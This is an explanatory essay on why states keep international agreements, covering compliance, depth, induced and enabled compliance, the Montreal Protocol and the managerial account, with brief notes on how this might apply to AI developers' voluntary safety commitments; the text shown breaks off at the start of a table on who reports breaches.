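# Why states keep international agreements, and whether the same reasons hold for AI companies' voluntary commitments

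## What it means to comply with an international agreement

A state complies with an international agreement when its conduct matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason. States make agreements about trade, weapons, pollution, fisheries and the treatment of their own citizens, and lawyers and political scientists have long asked why governments keep them when doing so is to their disadvantage. A similar question now applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because several have published safety promises that no law obliged them to make. The research on states is older and far larger, and the vocabulary for both cases comes from it.

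### Treaties and other promises

The usual legal definition of a treaty comes from Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever the document is called. Conventions, covenants, protocols and accords can therefore all be treaties. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), the political scientist Beth Simmons put the number in effect at some 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between two.

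A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state usually consents by signing the text and later ratifying it, and in most countries ratification requires a vote in the legislature. Between signing and ratification, the state already has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes how some provisions apply to it, unless the treaty prohibits this, so two parties to the same treaty can have different duties.

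Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to perform it in good faith, a principle known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform, so a government is still in breach if its parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute. How strict the duty is depends on the treaty's wording. As Simmons explains, "must" is used in hard law and "should" in soft law, and one treaty can contain both.

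States also make agreements that they do not intend as law, such as joint declarations and many memoranda of understanding. These can look much like treaties, and the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law, is still discussing where the boundary lies. Its special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, took up the distinction and proposed six draft conclusions, but the Commission's session was shortened and it had no time to debate them in plenary (International Law Commission, 2025). By June 2026, the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements (Fife, 2026).

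A state that abandons a non-binding agreement may anger its partners, but it has broken no law. There is some evidence that this difference matters to people outside foreign ministries. Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents became much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. She cautions that attitudes in a survey do not easily turn into electoral pressure.

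A company's voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires it to make. It is even less like a treaty than a non-binding agreement between states is. The Vienna Convention covers only states, and often the commitment has no other party, because the company writes the text itself, addresses it to the public and can usually change it alone. But a company is in one respect easier to hold to its promise than a state is, because it operates under a government with courts and police, which could make the promise a legal duty.

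### Why compliance puzzles scholars

The legal scholar Louis Henkin judged in *How Nations Behave* that nearly every state respects international law and keeps its own obligations "almost all of the time". States do this with no government above them. Simmons (1998) pointed out in *Compliance with International Agreements* that central enforcement is unlikely and that keeping an agreement can disadvantage a state in the short term. The older assumption in her field, that governments guard their freedom of action jealously, would also lead one to expect states to break agreements often.

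Even Hans Morgenthau, a leading sceptic who thought that power drives world politics, conceded that over four centuries states had in most instances "scrupulously observed" international law. He attributed this to interests that happened to coincide, or to the prevailing balance of power.

*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer, 2014) describes three responses to Henkin's sentence. Some readers take it as evidence that international law works. Others accept the observation but reject the inference, because states might have behaved the same way with no law at all. Still others doubt the observation, since breaches may be fairly common in some areas of law. The objection to the inference is the more damaging one. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) states that if legal rules simply mirror what states already do, compliance is perfect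 and the law achieves nothing.

### Compliance, implementation, effectiveness and depth

A country can comply with an agreement without changing its behavior. Suppose a country's fleet would land 10,000 tonnes of cod a year without a treaty, and the country joins one that limits its catch to 12,000 tonnes. The fleet keeps landing 10,000 tonnes, so the country complies fully even though the treaty has not reduced its catch.

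A state complies with a fishing agreement if its catch stays within the agreed limit, whatever its motive. Under the definition that Simmons adopts from the political scientist Oran Young, only a significant departure counts as non-compliance, so exceeding the limit by a few tonnes might not count.

Implementation is the set of laws, budgets and procedures a party uses to put an agreement into effect at home. For the cod treaty, this would mean a licensing law, harbour inspectors and money for patrol boats. The country can comply with the 12,000-tonne limit without any of these. If the limit were tighter, it could pass a very good fisheries act and still exceed the limit if nobody checked the landings.

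Effectiveness is how much an agreement changes behaviour or solves the problem it addresses, compared with having no agreement. An agreement can change behaviour without solving the problem. For example, a fishing treaty might halve the cod catch while warmer water continues to kill the cod. Raustiala prefers to measure the change in behaviour because many factors affect a complex problem, and analysts often cannot isolate the treaty's contribution to solving it.

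Depth is how far an agreement requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom introduced this sense of the term in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They measure depth by the level written into the treaty, whether or not the parties reach it. For a party that would have been at 10,000 tonnes without the agreement, the 12,000-tonne limit has no depth, while a limit of 6,000 tonnes has a depth of 4,000.

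The table follows the same fleet, which would land 10,000 tonnes without a treaty, through four outcomes.

| Treaty limit (tonnes) | Actual catch (tonnes) | Compliance | Depth (tonnes) | Reduction due to the treaty (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 10,000 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | Yes | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 6,000 | 7,000 | No | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 10,000 | No | 4,000 | 0 |

A country that catches 7,000 tonnes of cod under a treaty limit of 6,000 is in breach. But if it would have caught more without the treaty, the treaty has protected more cod than a limit so generous that every country can meet it without reducing its catch. Meyer suspects that under much of international law, including human rights treaties, states fall short at any given moment but still behave better over time than they otherwise would have.

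The international whaling treaties are a historical example of a generous limit. Raustiala writes that for most of their existence, they set total quotas at roughly the level the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance seemed nearly perfect, and behaviour hardly changed. But later evidence shows that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch reports and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin.

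Raustiala uses an example from domestic law to show the opposite pattern, in which a law can change behavior even while it is being broken. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s the city exceeded the federal ozone limit on as many as 180 days a year, but the estimate for 1999 was under 60. He allows that other causes may have contributed, but few people would conclude from the continuing breach that the Act had no effect.

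A state can also comply by accident. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. The Soviet economy collapsed after that baseline year, so, as Meyer notes, Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A Russian target that could look demanding against the 1990 level therefore required little or no further reduction after ratification.

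As the example shows, depth and effectiveness are both hard to measure because each depends on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the state of affairs at signature or extending the trend of earlier years, and they admit that either estimate is crude. Events occasionally allow a cleaner comparison, though seldom for treaties. In the 1990s the US state of Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably. Raustiala reports that in the opening months the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, most of them from out of state. The old limit had evidently restrained a small group of drivers and made little difference to the rest, including most residents. A count of speeding tickets would not have shown this.

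### Why nobody knows the overall rate

Henkin's "almost all" sounds like a percentage, but Simmons finds it far from clear what the denominator would be. If 200 boats covered by the cod treaty each land fish on 100 days a year, their country has 20,000 occasions to keep or break the rules. Fifty illegal landings then give a compliance rate of 99.75 per cent, but if they push the national catch over its annual limit, the rate counted by country and year is zero. Measuring compliance with the ban on aggression would similarly require deciding whether every day a state does not invade its neighbour counts as compliance. Researchers looking at the same conduct have therefore disagreed sharply over whether law governs "most" foreign policy.

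Breaches are also hard to count, because many treaties allow more than one reading. Investment treaties commonly promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", and Meyer observes that no one can say whether a state has complied until someone settles what the phrase requires. Governments also stall, act ambiguously or, like the Soviet whalers, conceal what they do.

The lawyer Roger Fisher separated compliance with standing rules, which he called first-order, from compliance with a specific decision by a court or panel, which he called second-order. Second-order compliance seems easier to measure, because a researcher can list the decisions and check what each losing government did next. But few disputes reach a ruling. During the Cold War the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decided on average one contested case a year. In Simmons's view, governments that agree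 to go before a court are also likely to be those already willing to make concessions, so a good record among them is weak evidence about other governments. Henkin's claim is best taken as the judgement of a well-informed observer rather than a measurement.

### Four families of explanation

In her 1998 review, Simmons grouped explanations of compliance into four families. Realists hold that power and interest decide what states do, and that law has force only where it coincides with them. Rational functionalists hold that states make agreements to solve problems they cannot solve alone, and keep them because a breach would damage their reputation and lose them later cooperation. Scholars of the domestic regime expect liberal democracies to comply more readily than other types of government, because they are used to legal limits on power and because citizens' groups can hold leaders to the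 rules. Normative scholars explain compliance mainly by beliefs about which rules are legitimate and how a state ought to behave.

Simmons stressed that the families overlap, and she found most of the statistical work of the time unconvincing on cause and effect. By 2010 she could report that the data were much better, especially on human rights, and that researchers had become less interested in labels and were testing particular mechanisms.

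The underlying disagreement is about whether compliance comes from inside or outside the party. A party may keep a rule because of its own courts, voters, convictions or officials' habits. Or it may do so because others can punish a breach, reward good conduct, or supply the money and skill that a willing party lacks. Anyone designing an agreement can use this distinction to decide whether to spend effort on domestic allies, penalties or assistance. The source of compliance also affects how much an agreement can require. Downs and colleagues argue that deep agreements, unlike shallow ones, will not hold without enforcement.

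The answers found for states may not apply to companies. A company has no voters and does not ratify agreements, but it has owners, staff, customers and competitors, and it depends on suppliers who may be able to stop its work.

The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. Training and running these models takes very large numbers of AI chips, which are processors built to do many calculations at once. Nvidia designs a large share of these chips. Some developers own data centres full of them, while others rent computing power over the internet from compute providers, also called cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

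## Spontaneous, induced and enabled compliance

To find out whether a party's compliance depends on outsiders, one can ask what the party would do without their pressure or help. Suppose a cod treaty limits a country to 6,000 tonnes, the country lands exactly that much, and its neighbours then drop a threat to close their ports to its fish. If the catch rises because the threat has gone, the compliance was induced, meaning that it occurred because of outsiders' rewards or penalties. If the catch stays at 6,000 tonnes and the country was receiving no help either, its compliance is spontaneous, meaning that it needs neither outside pressure nor outside help.

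Compliance is enabled when a party wants to comply but can do so only with outside help. Suppose the government wants to hold the catch at 6,000 tonnes but has no patrol boats, so its neighbours lend it some and train its inspectors. If the catch rises when this support ends, even though the government still wants to hold it down, the compliance was enabled. Other kinds of help include money, extra time and clearer rules.

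The tests depend on who counts as an outsider. For a state, outsiders include other governments, international organisations and foreign firms, but not its own courts, voters or ministries. A government that keeps a treaty because its supreme court would otherwise rule against it therefore complies spontaneously, even if reluctantly.

This three-part division combines two existing distinctions. One comes from the study of regulation, where Parker and Nielsen's *Compliance* separates spontaneous from enforced compliance. They adapted the Table of Eleven, a checklist that Dick Ruimschotel developed with the Dutch Ministry of Justice to judge whether officials could enforce a new law in a way that would lead people to obey it. Spontaneous factors are those that would lead people to comply even without government education, assistance, monitoring, inspection or enforcement.

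Parker and Nielsen's classification differs from the three-part division in two ways. They list government assistance together with punishment under enforced compliance, whereas the three-part division separates them because help and punishment remove different obstacles. The second difference matters more for companies than for states. Parker and Nielsen count pressure from customers, investors and trading partners as spontaneous because it does not come from the regulator. Under the three-part division, compliance is induced if it follows a trading partner's threat to take its business elsewhere, because the trading partner is an outsider imposing a penalty.

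The other distinction comes from research on human rights. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, list four mechanisms that move governments and other actors from accepting a rule to following it: coercion, incentives, persuasion and capacity-building. Incentives produce induced compliance, and so does coercion from abroad. Capacity-building produces enabled compliance. Persuasion changes what a party wants, so Risse and Börzel expect its effects to last longer than those of incentives, which leave the party's interests as they were. But they find that persuasion by argument alone is extremely rare in international affairs.

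### Two kinds of spontaneous compliance

In the late 1990s, the legal scholar Harold Koh distinguished four ways conduct can match a rule. In coincidence, the rule plays no part, as when heavy traffic keeps a driver below the speed limit. In conformity, the driver knows the limit and keeps to it when that is convenient, but feels little or no duty to do so. In what Koh calls compliance, the driver slows down to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, such as a fine from a speed camera. In obedience, the driver has adopted the limit as a personal standard and keeps to it even on an empty road at night.

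Koh uses "compliance" more narrowly than Simmons, who adopts Young's definition, under which all four drivers comply. Koh's sense corresponds roughly to induced compliance. His four relations don't include enabled compliance, because he was asking why a party follows a rule rather than whether it is able to.

Coincidence and obedience both count as spontaneous compliance, but the rule makes a difference only in obedience. Without the speed limit, the driver in traffic would go at the same speed, while the driver on the empty road might go faster. To tell the two apart, one has to imagine removing the limit itself, because removing only the speed camera would not change either driver's speed.

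When a country complies spontaneously, the treaty may therefore have changed nothing, as with the 12,000-tonne catch limit for a fleet that lands 10,000. Or it may have changed a great deal through domestic internalisation, the process by which an international rule becomes part of a party's own law, routines, politics or convictions. Conformity is an intermediate case, in which the rule has some influence, but only where following it takes little effort.

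### A worked illustration

Ratner (2022), in *Why Over-Comply with International Law?*, sums up the rationalist view of compliance in a simple rule: a state complies if it expects a breach to cost more than compliance does. To use this rule with the three types, one has to divide the cost of a breach into parts. A party that is able to comply does so if

b + d + r + p·s ≥ c

Here b is the benefit the party itself gets from following the rule, and d is the domestic harm it suffers from breaking it, such as lost lawsuits or votes. Outsiders offer a reward r, detect a breach with probability p, and then impose a penalty s. The numbers in the table are invented, and the cost of complying, c, is 4 throughout.

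| Country's situation | b | d | r | p·s | Total | Total without r and p·s | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the conduct itself | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Spontaneous |
| Fears an outside penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 5 | 1 | Induced |
| Answers to its own courts and voters | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Spontaneous |
| Answers to its own courts and voters, but has too few inspectors | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Enabled, if help arrives |

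The country that fears a penalty complies because 5 is more than 4. Without the penalty, its total falls to 1 and it breaks the rule. The calculation also assumes that outsiders punish every breach they detect. If they punish only half, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2, the total is 3, and the country breaks the rule although the penalty on paper is unchanged. The country would also break the rule if it wrongly thought nobody was watching. Parker and Nielsen therefore ask separately about the risks of inspection, detection and sanction, and about what people believe those risks to be.

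Outside pressure on Japan's whaling worked for a time. Corcaci's *Not just carrots and sticks* describes how the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic. Japan replaced the programme with a new one, which Corcaci counts as initial compliance, but questioned the Court's legitimacy. After a diplomatic backlash, Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling. The inequality assumes that a party can only comply or breach, but a state can often withdraw from the treaty instead.

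The country that answers to its own courts and voters has the same total as the country that fears a penalty, but it keeps complying when outsiders lose interest. Its d of 4 may exist only because of the treaty, for example, if the legislature turned the treaty into a statute that citizens can sue under. Without the treaty, this country's total would be 1, while the country that gains from the conduct itself would still have a total of 5.

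The last country in the table has good reason to comply but lacks the means. Suppose compliance takes three inspection teams and the country has one. Raising the penalty from 8 to 80 would strengthen its motive but give it no more teams. It could comply if a neighbour lent it two. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes argue that breaches often do not result from a calculated decision, and parties that are willing but unable to comply are central to their argument.

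Bhutan struggled for a decade to report on its hazardous waste under the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in such waste. According to Corcaci, the convention's implementation committee arranged training, technical assistance and money, and Bhutan had submitted complete reports by 2020. Help was evidently enough, but nobody tried penalties first, so the case does not show that penalties would have failed.

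Enabled compliance can turn into spontaneous compliance. If the visiting inspection teams train local staff who stay in their jobs, the country still complies after the visitors leave, but not if the visitors did all the work themselves. The removal test can therefore give different results for the same country in the first and tenth years of a programme.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Developed countries had to phase out the main CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Governments had several reasons to comply, and the treaty's institutions both pressured and helped them to do so.

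Some countries that produced CFCs stood to benefit from phasing them out. Ratner cites an estimate that the phase-out would save the United States $6.4 trillion by 2075 in costs linked to skin cancer. The United States was already restricting CFCs under domestic law, and manufacturers able to supply substitutes could expect new demand. The members of what is now the European Union had more to lose, because in the mid-1980s they made more than 40 per cent of the world's CFCs and exported more than anyone else.

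The American estimate does not give the value of b in the inequality, because CFCs released anywhere damage the same ozone layer and part of the saving therefore depended on what other countries did. The United States might have made some cuts alone, but it could not have protected its citizens' skin by itself, so it had good reason to want a treaty that bound others.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries with less interest of their own a reason to join by penalizing those that stayed out. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) explains that Article 4 obliges parties to restrict trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in certain products that contain them. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. However, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) notes that the Implementation Committee,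 made up of ten parties, also reviewed data from non-parties to decide which of them merited an exemption. A country could therefore escape the restrictions without joining if it could show that it followed the rules.

In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, initially with $240 million, to pay for projects in developing countries. Werksman says its purposes are to encourage these countries to join and to support their efforts to comply. In the typology, encouragement to join counts as a reward and support for compliance counts as help, and the same grant can serve as both.

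A grant can enable compliance or induce it, and the difference would show if the Fund paid in advance and let countries keep the money whatever they did. A government that wanted to phase out CFCs but could not afford new equipment would still buy the equipment, so its compliance is enabled. A government interested only in the reward would keep the money and go on using CFCs, so its compliance under the Fund's real conditions is induced.

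Reporting under the treaty provides evidence of both uses. Parties must submit data on the chemicals they produce and use, but in the early years many did not. Victor judges that money from the Fund for gathering data and building administrative capacity did more to improve reporting by developing countries than the Implementation Committee's own work. But when the committee threatened to remove Mauritania's funding, the country produced its data almost immediately, so a lack of capacity was probably not the main obstacle.

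### Russia's breach

Russia is the hardest of the Montreal cases to classify. The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1988. In 1990 it made 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, 110,000 of them in Russia. Shortly after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia ratified a stricter version of the treaty. In May 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop producing and consuming several of the chemicals by the deadline of 1 January 1996.

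Up to that point Russia had complied, as the parties stated in a December 1995 decision published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). But Werksman reports that Russia itself admitted its record resulted from the collapse of industrial production, not from policies adopted to meet the treaty. This was coincidence in Koh's sense, and no penalty or grant had produced it. An expert panel advising the parties even considered that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out, because Russian firms that depended on the chemicals would go bankrupt. The panel advised against doing nothing, which could have eliminated thousands of jobs across the region.

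Russia asked for a grace period of up to five years, financial and technical assistance, and no further restrictions on its exports. The other parties did not formally extend the deadline, and over Russia's objections they combined pressure with help. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* limits Russia's exports of the chemicals to certain former Soviet republics, which may not re-export them to other parties. It also recommends "international assistance to enable compliance", but makes payment depend on settling any questions about Russia's reports.

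Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the money was to come from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund for environmental projects. Victor reports that the Facility would pay only if the Implementation Committee approved Russia's plan for returning to compliance.

It is debatable whether Russia was willing to comply but unable to. Its government repeatedly declared its commitment to the treaty, and Werksman points out that an unwilling Russia could have given notice and left. But he also notes that by leaving, Russia would have lost export markets in developing countries and trade in products containing the chemicals, and that its weakened economy depended on the goodwill of the industrialised countries that supported the treaty. Its willingness was therefore at least partly induced.

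Strictly speaking, Russia could also have complied. In Werksman's account, it could restrain its industrial output, switch to expensive imported substitutes or violate the treaty. Either of the first two options would have hurt an economy already in collapse. What governments describe as incapacity is often a very high cost of compliance (c in the inequality), which a large enough reward or penalty could in principle outweigh. Help lowers that cost instead, and for Russia it was the more humane choice and probably the more realistic one.

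UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* confirms that Russia broke the treaty in 1996. Another decision published by UNEP gives Russia's CFC consumption as 20,990 tonnes in 1995 and 12,345 in 1996, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. Consumption fell by about 41 per cent in the year Russia went from compliance to breach. The decision does not separate the effects of policy, foreign aid and the state of the economy, so the fall cannot be credited to any one of them.

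Russia expected to remain in breach until at least 2000. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substances Consumption Phase-Out Project*, a progress report on aid to Russia, lists both a Special Initiative by donors to help close down production and government resolutions to ban production. By then donors were paying for closure while Russian law was beginning to require it, so the removal test would have to separate two causes that arrived together.

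### Mixed motives

A party can have several sufficient reasons to comply. Suppose again that c is 4, and that b is 1, d is 4 and the expected penalty is 4. Then b, d and the penalty add up to 9. Without the penalty the total is 5, which is still more than c, so the country would comply anyway. The test correctly classifies this compliance as spontaneous, although the country's ministers might talk a lot about the penalty if an official asked them why it complies.

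Reasons can also substitute for one another. Suppose b is 1, d is 2, r is 1 and the expected penalty is 1, for a total of 5. If outsiders withdraw only the reward or only the penalty, the total is 4 and the country still complies. If they withdraw both, the total is 3 and the country breaks the rule. A researcher who removed one cause at a time would conclude that outside incentives made no difference. The test for induced compliance therefore has to remove all outside rewards and penalties together.

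Some outside actions are hard to classify as either pressure or help. Victor describes 16 cases in which the Implementation Committee invited countries to explain why they had persistently failed to report data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data with them or sent it shortly before the meeting. These results do not show whether the invitations worked as pressure or as help. They may have been a mild penalty, because an official had to admit a failure in front of other governments, but they may also have helped by bringing a neglected task to the attention of someone senior enough to get it done.

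Risse and Börzel expect such mixtures to be normal, and observe that outsiders mostly combine argument with incentives. Corcaci compared more than 20 environmental disputes and found that sanctions and cooperation can both succeed under particular conditions. He recommends procedures that begin with voluntary assistance and suspend a country's rights only if its violations persist. A government that accepts assistance under such a procedure may also be thinking about the suspension that would follow a refusal.

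### Over-compliance

States sometimes do more than an agreement requires, which Ratner calls over-compliance. Under the Montreal Protocol, 137 countries, 132 of them developing, ended their use of CFCs ahead of schedule. Indonesia cut its use from 9,012 weighted tonnes in 1996 to zero in 2008, two years before its deadline.

The inequality explains why a party reaches the required level, but not why it would accept the added burden of over-complying. Reaching the required level and exceeding it can have different causes, so the removal test has to be applied to each separately.

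Sometimes a state exceeds an agreement's requirements for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Sweden introduced paid parental leave for both women and men in 1974, long before it joined the European Union, so it was a coincidence that its policy exceeded the Union's minimum. In her three case studies, on parental leave, greenhouse gas emissions and child labour, Ratner finds that such domestic preferences are the main cause of over-compliance. She also finds outside influence. Policymakers in Lithuania told her that the Union had shaped their debate about more equal leave, and a country that hopes to join an organisation may exceed its standards to show that it will be a reliable member.

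A government may also do more than a standard requires as insurance against an accidental breach. Suppose that a country may emit 100 tonnes of a chemical each year, and that its actual emissions can be up to 10 tonnes above or below the planned amount. If the government plans for 100 tonnes, it will exceed the limit in about half of all years, so it may plan for 90 to be sure of staying within it. The extra cut of 10 tonnes may come from fear of the penalty for a breach rather than from generosity. In that case both the compliance and the extra cut are induced.

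Ratner suggests that countries may have phased out CFCs early partly as insurance, because governments could not fully predict or control consumption and smuggling. She also mentions simpler explanations. Many countries had used few CFCs to begin with, some had efficient administrations, the Multilateral Fund paid part of the cost, and substitutes became cheaper. She discusses the treaty to show that over-compliance is common, and does not test these explanations against one another.

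### Anticipated penalties

A penalty can change conduct without anyone imposing it. Besides the trade restrictions already in force, the Montreal Protocol provides for a wider ban on products made with, but not containing, the controlled chemicals, which could include electronic goods. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not yet technically or financially feasible, but kept the question under review. Werksman counts the possibility of this ban among Russia's reasons for staying in the treaty. If he is right, the ban influenced Russia even though nobody had applied it.

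The inequality allows for this, because p·s is the penalty that the party expects. Observers, however, see only the penalties that outsiders impose. If a threat is fully credible, every party complies and outsiders punish nobody, so the record looks the same as it would if all the parties were acting spontaneously or the agreement required nothing difficult. *The Engines of Compliance* (2013), an Opinio Juris online symposium on compliance research, identifies this ambiguity as a central problem for the field.

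Counting sanctions therefore cannot show whether compliance is induced. Better evidence comes from moments when a threat appears, disappears or becomes less believable while other conditions stay much the same. Mauritania's reporting is informative because the threat to its funding came at a known time. The trade restrictions on non-parties were in the original treaty, so most countries have no earlier period under the same rules for comparison.

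## The managerial account: unclear rules, weak capacity and delay

In the managerial account, calculated violations are the exception. On this view, most breaches, like Bhutan's late waste reports, stem from unclear rules, weak capacity or delay, and the best response is dialogue and help. Its best-known advocates are Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force. They set out the argument in the 1993 article *On compliance* and extended it in *The new sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1995). They focus on regulatory treaties, which manage shared problems such as pollution or nuclear weapons over many years.

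### Why states would tend to comply

Chayes and Chayes reason that officials have too little time to keep reassessing whether a treaty serves their country's interests, so they follow the existing rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. Reassessing a cod limit every month, for example, would require them to collect data, consult several ministries and guess how other countries would react. Habit strengthens this tendency to follow the rule. Once a treaty is in force, its terms become part of the rules a ministry works by, and an official who proposes to break them openly has to win over colleagues who expect to follow them.

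The terms are also likely to suit the government, because it helped to write them and could have refused to join. Before the talks on the 1985 Vienna Convention, the ozone treaty that preceded the Montreal Protocol, the State Department had to clear the US position with agencies ranging from the Commerce Department to NASA. Such bargaining at home can change how a government sees its own interests. Negotiating also gives officials a personal stake in the agreement. For most of the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, many of the people at its meetings had drafted it, and a violation would have embarrassed them.

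Chayes and Chayes admit that this reasoning has limits. Powerful states have more say over the terms, and a government's incentives may have changed by the time it has to comply. Negotiators spent more than ten years on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and then a new US administration rejected the result. When breaches are widespread, Chayes and Chayes infer that the original bargain did not reflect the parties' interests well enough.

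They also think that governments feel a duty to keep treaties. Their example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have led the United States to build its own or take some other limited step. If the Soviet Union had built the same system in breach of the treaty, relations between the two countries would have worsened on every issue. They add that governments would not draft treaties so carefully unless they expected to be bound by the wording.

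Neither argument separates duty from self-interest. A state that fears a hostile reaction fears a penalty, and careful drafting makes sense whenever a breach would hurt the state for any reason. The argument from routine is stronger because it explains why officials comply when nobody is weighing the consequences.

### Why states break the rules anyway

Ambiguity is the first source of breach that Chayes and Chayes discuss. Negotiators often leave a phrase vague because they cannot agree on anything more exact, and they cannot foresee every case. Precision can make a treaty much longer. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was two or three pages long, while the later START treaty on nuclear arsenals was the size of a telephone book. Parties may also treat anything missing from a long list of prohibitions as permitted. GATT, for example, banned import quotas, but when American steelmakers demanded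 protection from Japanese competition, US trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which the Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Because the United States had imposed no official quota, lawyers could argue about whether it had broken the rule.

Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private behaviour. Any government can obey a nuclear test ban by not testing, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, it has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes a statute, detailed regulations, inspectors and money. Rich countries fail at this too. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments had export controls and presumably wanted them to work.

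Delay is a separate cause of non-compliance, since even a capable government needs time to rebuild an industry. Treaty drafters often plan for this by starting with light duties and adding to them. The Vienna Convention required little more than cooperation on ozone research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 per cent cut in CFC use by 2000, and in 1990 the parties raised this to a complete phase-out. A country judged partway through such a transition can look worse than it is. The lag is longest for human rights treaties, although Chayes and Chayes accept that some governments ratified them with no serious intention of keeping them.

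As lawyers, they prefer to call ambiguity, incapacity and delay "defences". If the other parties accept a defence offered in good faith, the conduct is not, strictly speaking, a violation. A country that exceeds its catch limit because it has too few inspectors has not complied, but a count of violations would leave it out once its partners accepted the excuse.

### The case against sanctions

Chayes and Chayes describe military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and say that governments seldom use them. The publisher's summary of *The New Sovereignty* concludes that sanctions cannot be relied on for enforcement. Their rare use is weak evidence for this, since a credible threat can work without being carried out.

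The objection that sanctions are illegitimate does not depend on how often governments use them. Under Section 301 of its trade law, the United States has punished countries it judged to be breaking GATT, and critics have argued that this itself breached GATT, which requires governments to settle disputes jointly. Chayes and Chayes also regard a system that relies on extensive coercion as authoritarian and unjust. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, found that illegitimacy was one of the main reasons scholars gave for opposing coercive enforcement, and concluded from this that demanding environmental treaties need stronger enforcement that the parties accept as legitimate.

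### The remedy, step by step

The managerial remedy starts with parties reporting on their own conduct, which can show early who is having difficulty. Outsiders then verify the reports. Verification does not have to catch every lapse. Officials in the Carter administration considered checks on an arms treaty adequate if they exposed significant evasion in time for the United States to respond.

Treaty officials or other governments then review the party's performance, ask why it has fallen short and agree on a plan for improvement. Hale (2017) points out in a conference draft, *Under What Conditions Does International Review Alter National Policy?*, that a review can help a government and put pressure on it at the same time.

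If the review shows that the parties disagree about what a rule means, a treaty body may have the authority to settle the question. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, used such authority to decide that it could make loans depend on the borrower's economic performance. Otherwise, the parties can clarify the rule in their next agreement. SALT I, the first US–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, banned deliberate concealment, but the United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters during construction. SALT II then expressly prohibited shelters that impede verification.

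If a party lacks the capacity to comply, the remedy is money, training or equipment, as with the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The whole process relies on persuasion. A party suspected of a breach has to explain its conduct, and the others examine its reasons, clarify the rule and offer help until no excuse remains. The party must then either comply or openly defy the rule, and Chayes and Chayes think open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

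They cite a Soviet radar as an example. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The radar at Krasnoyarsk stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. Soviet officials maintained for years that it tracked objects in space, but eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Persuasion was not the only reason, because the United States had tied progress on future arms control to settling the matter.

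### Who reports a breach

All of these steps depend on someone noticing that a party has fallen short, and governments are often unreliable at reporting their own failures. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) cites a US government survey which found that only 13 of 57 parties to seven environmental treaties filed any report in 1990. A UN survey two years later found that nearly all of the 164 states with reporting duties under the major human rights treaties were late with at least one report.

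Dai explains who fills the gap by asking whether the victims' own governments want to protect them, and whether victims of a breach can easily tell that they have been harmed and who did it. The answers give four arrangements.

| | Victims can easily detect the breach | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
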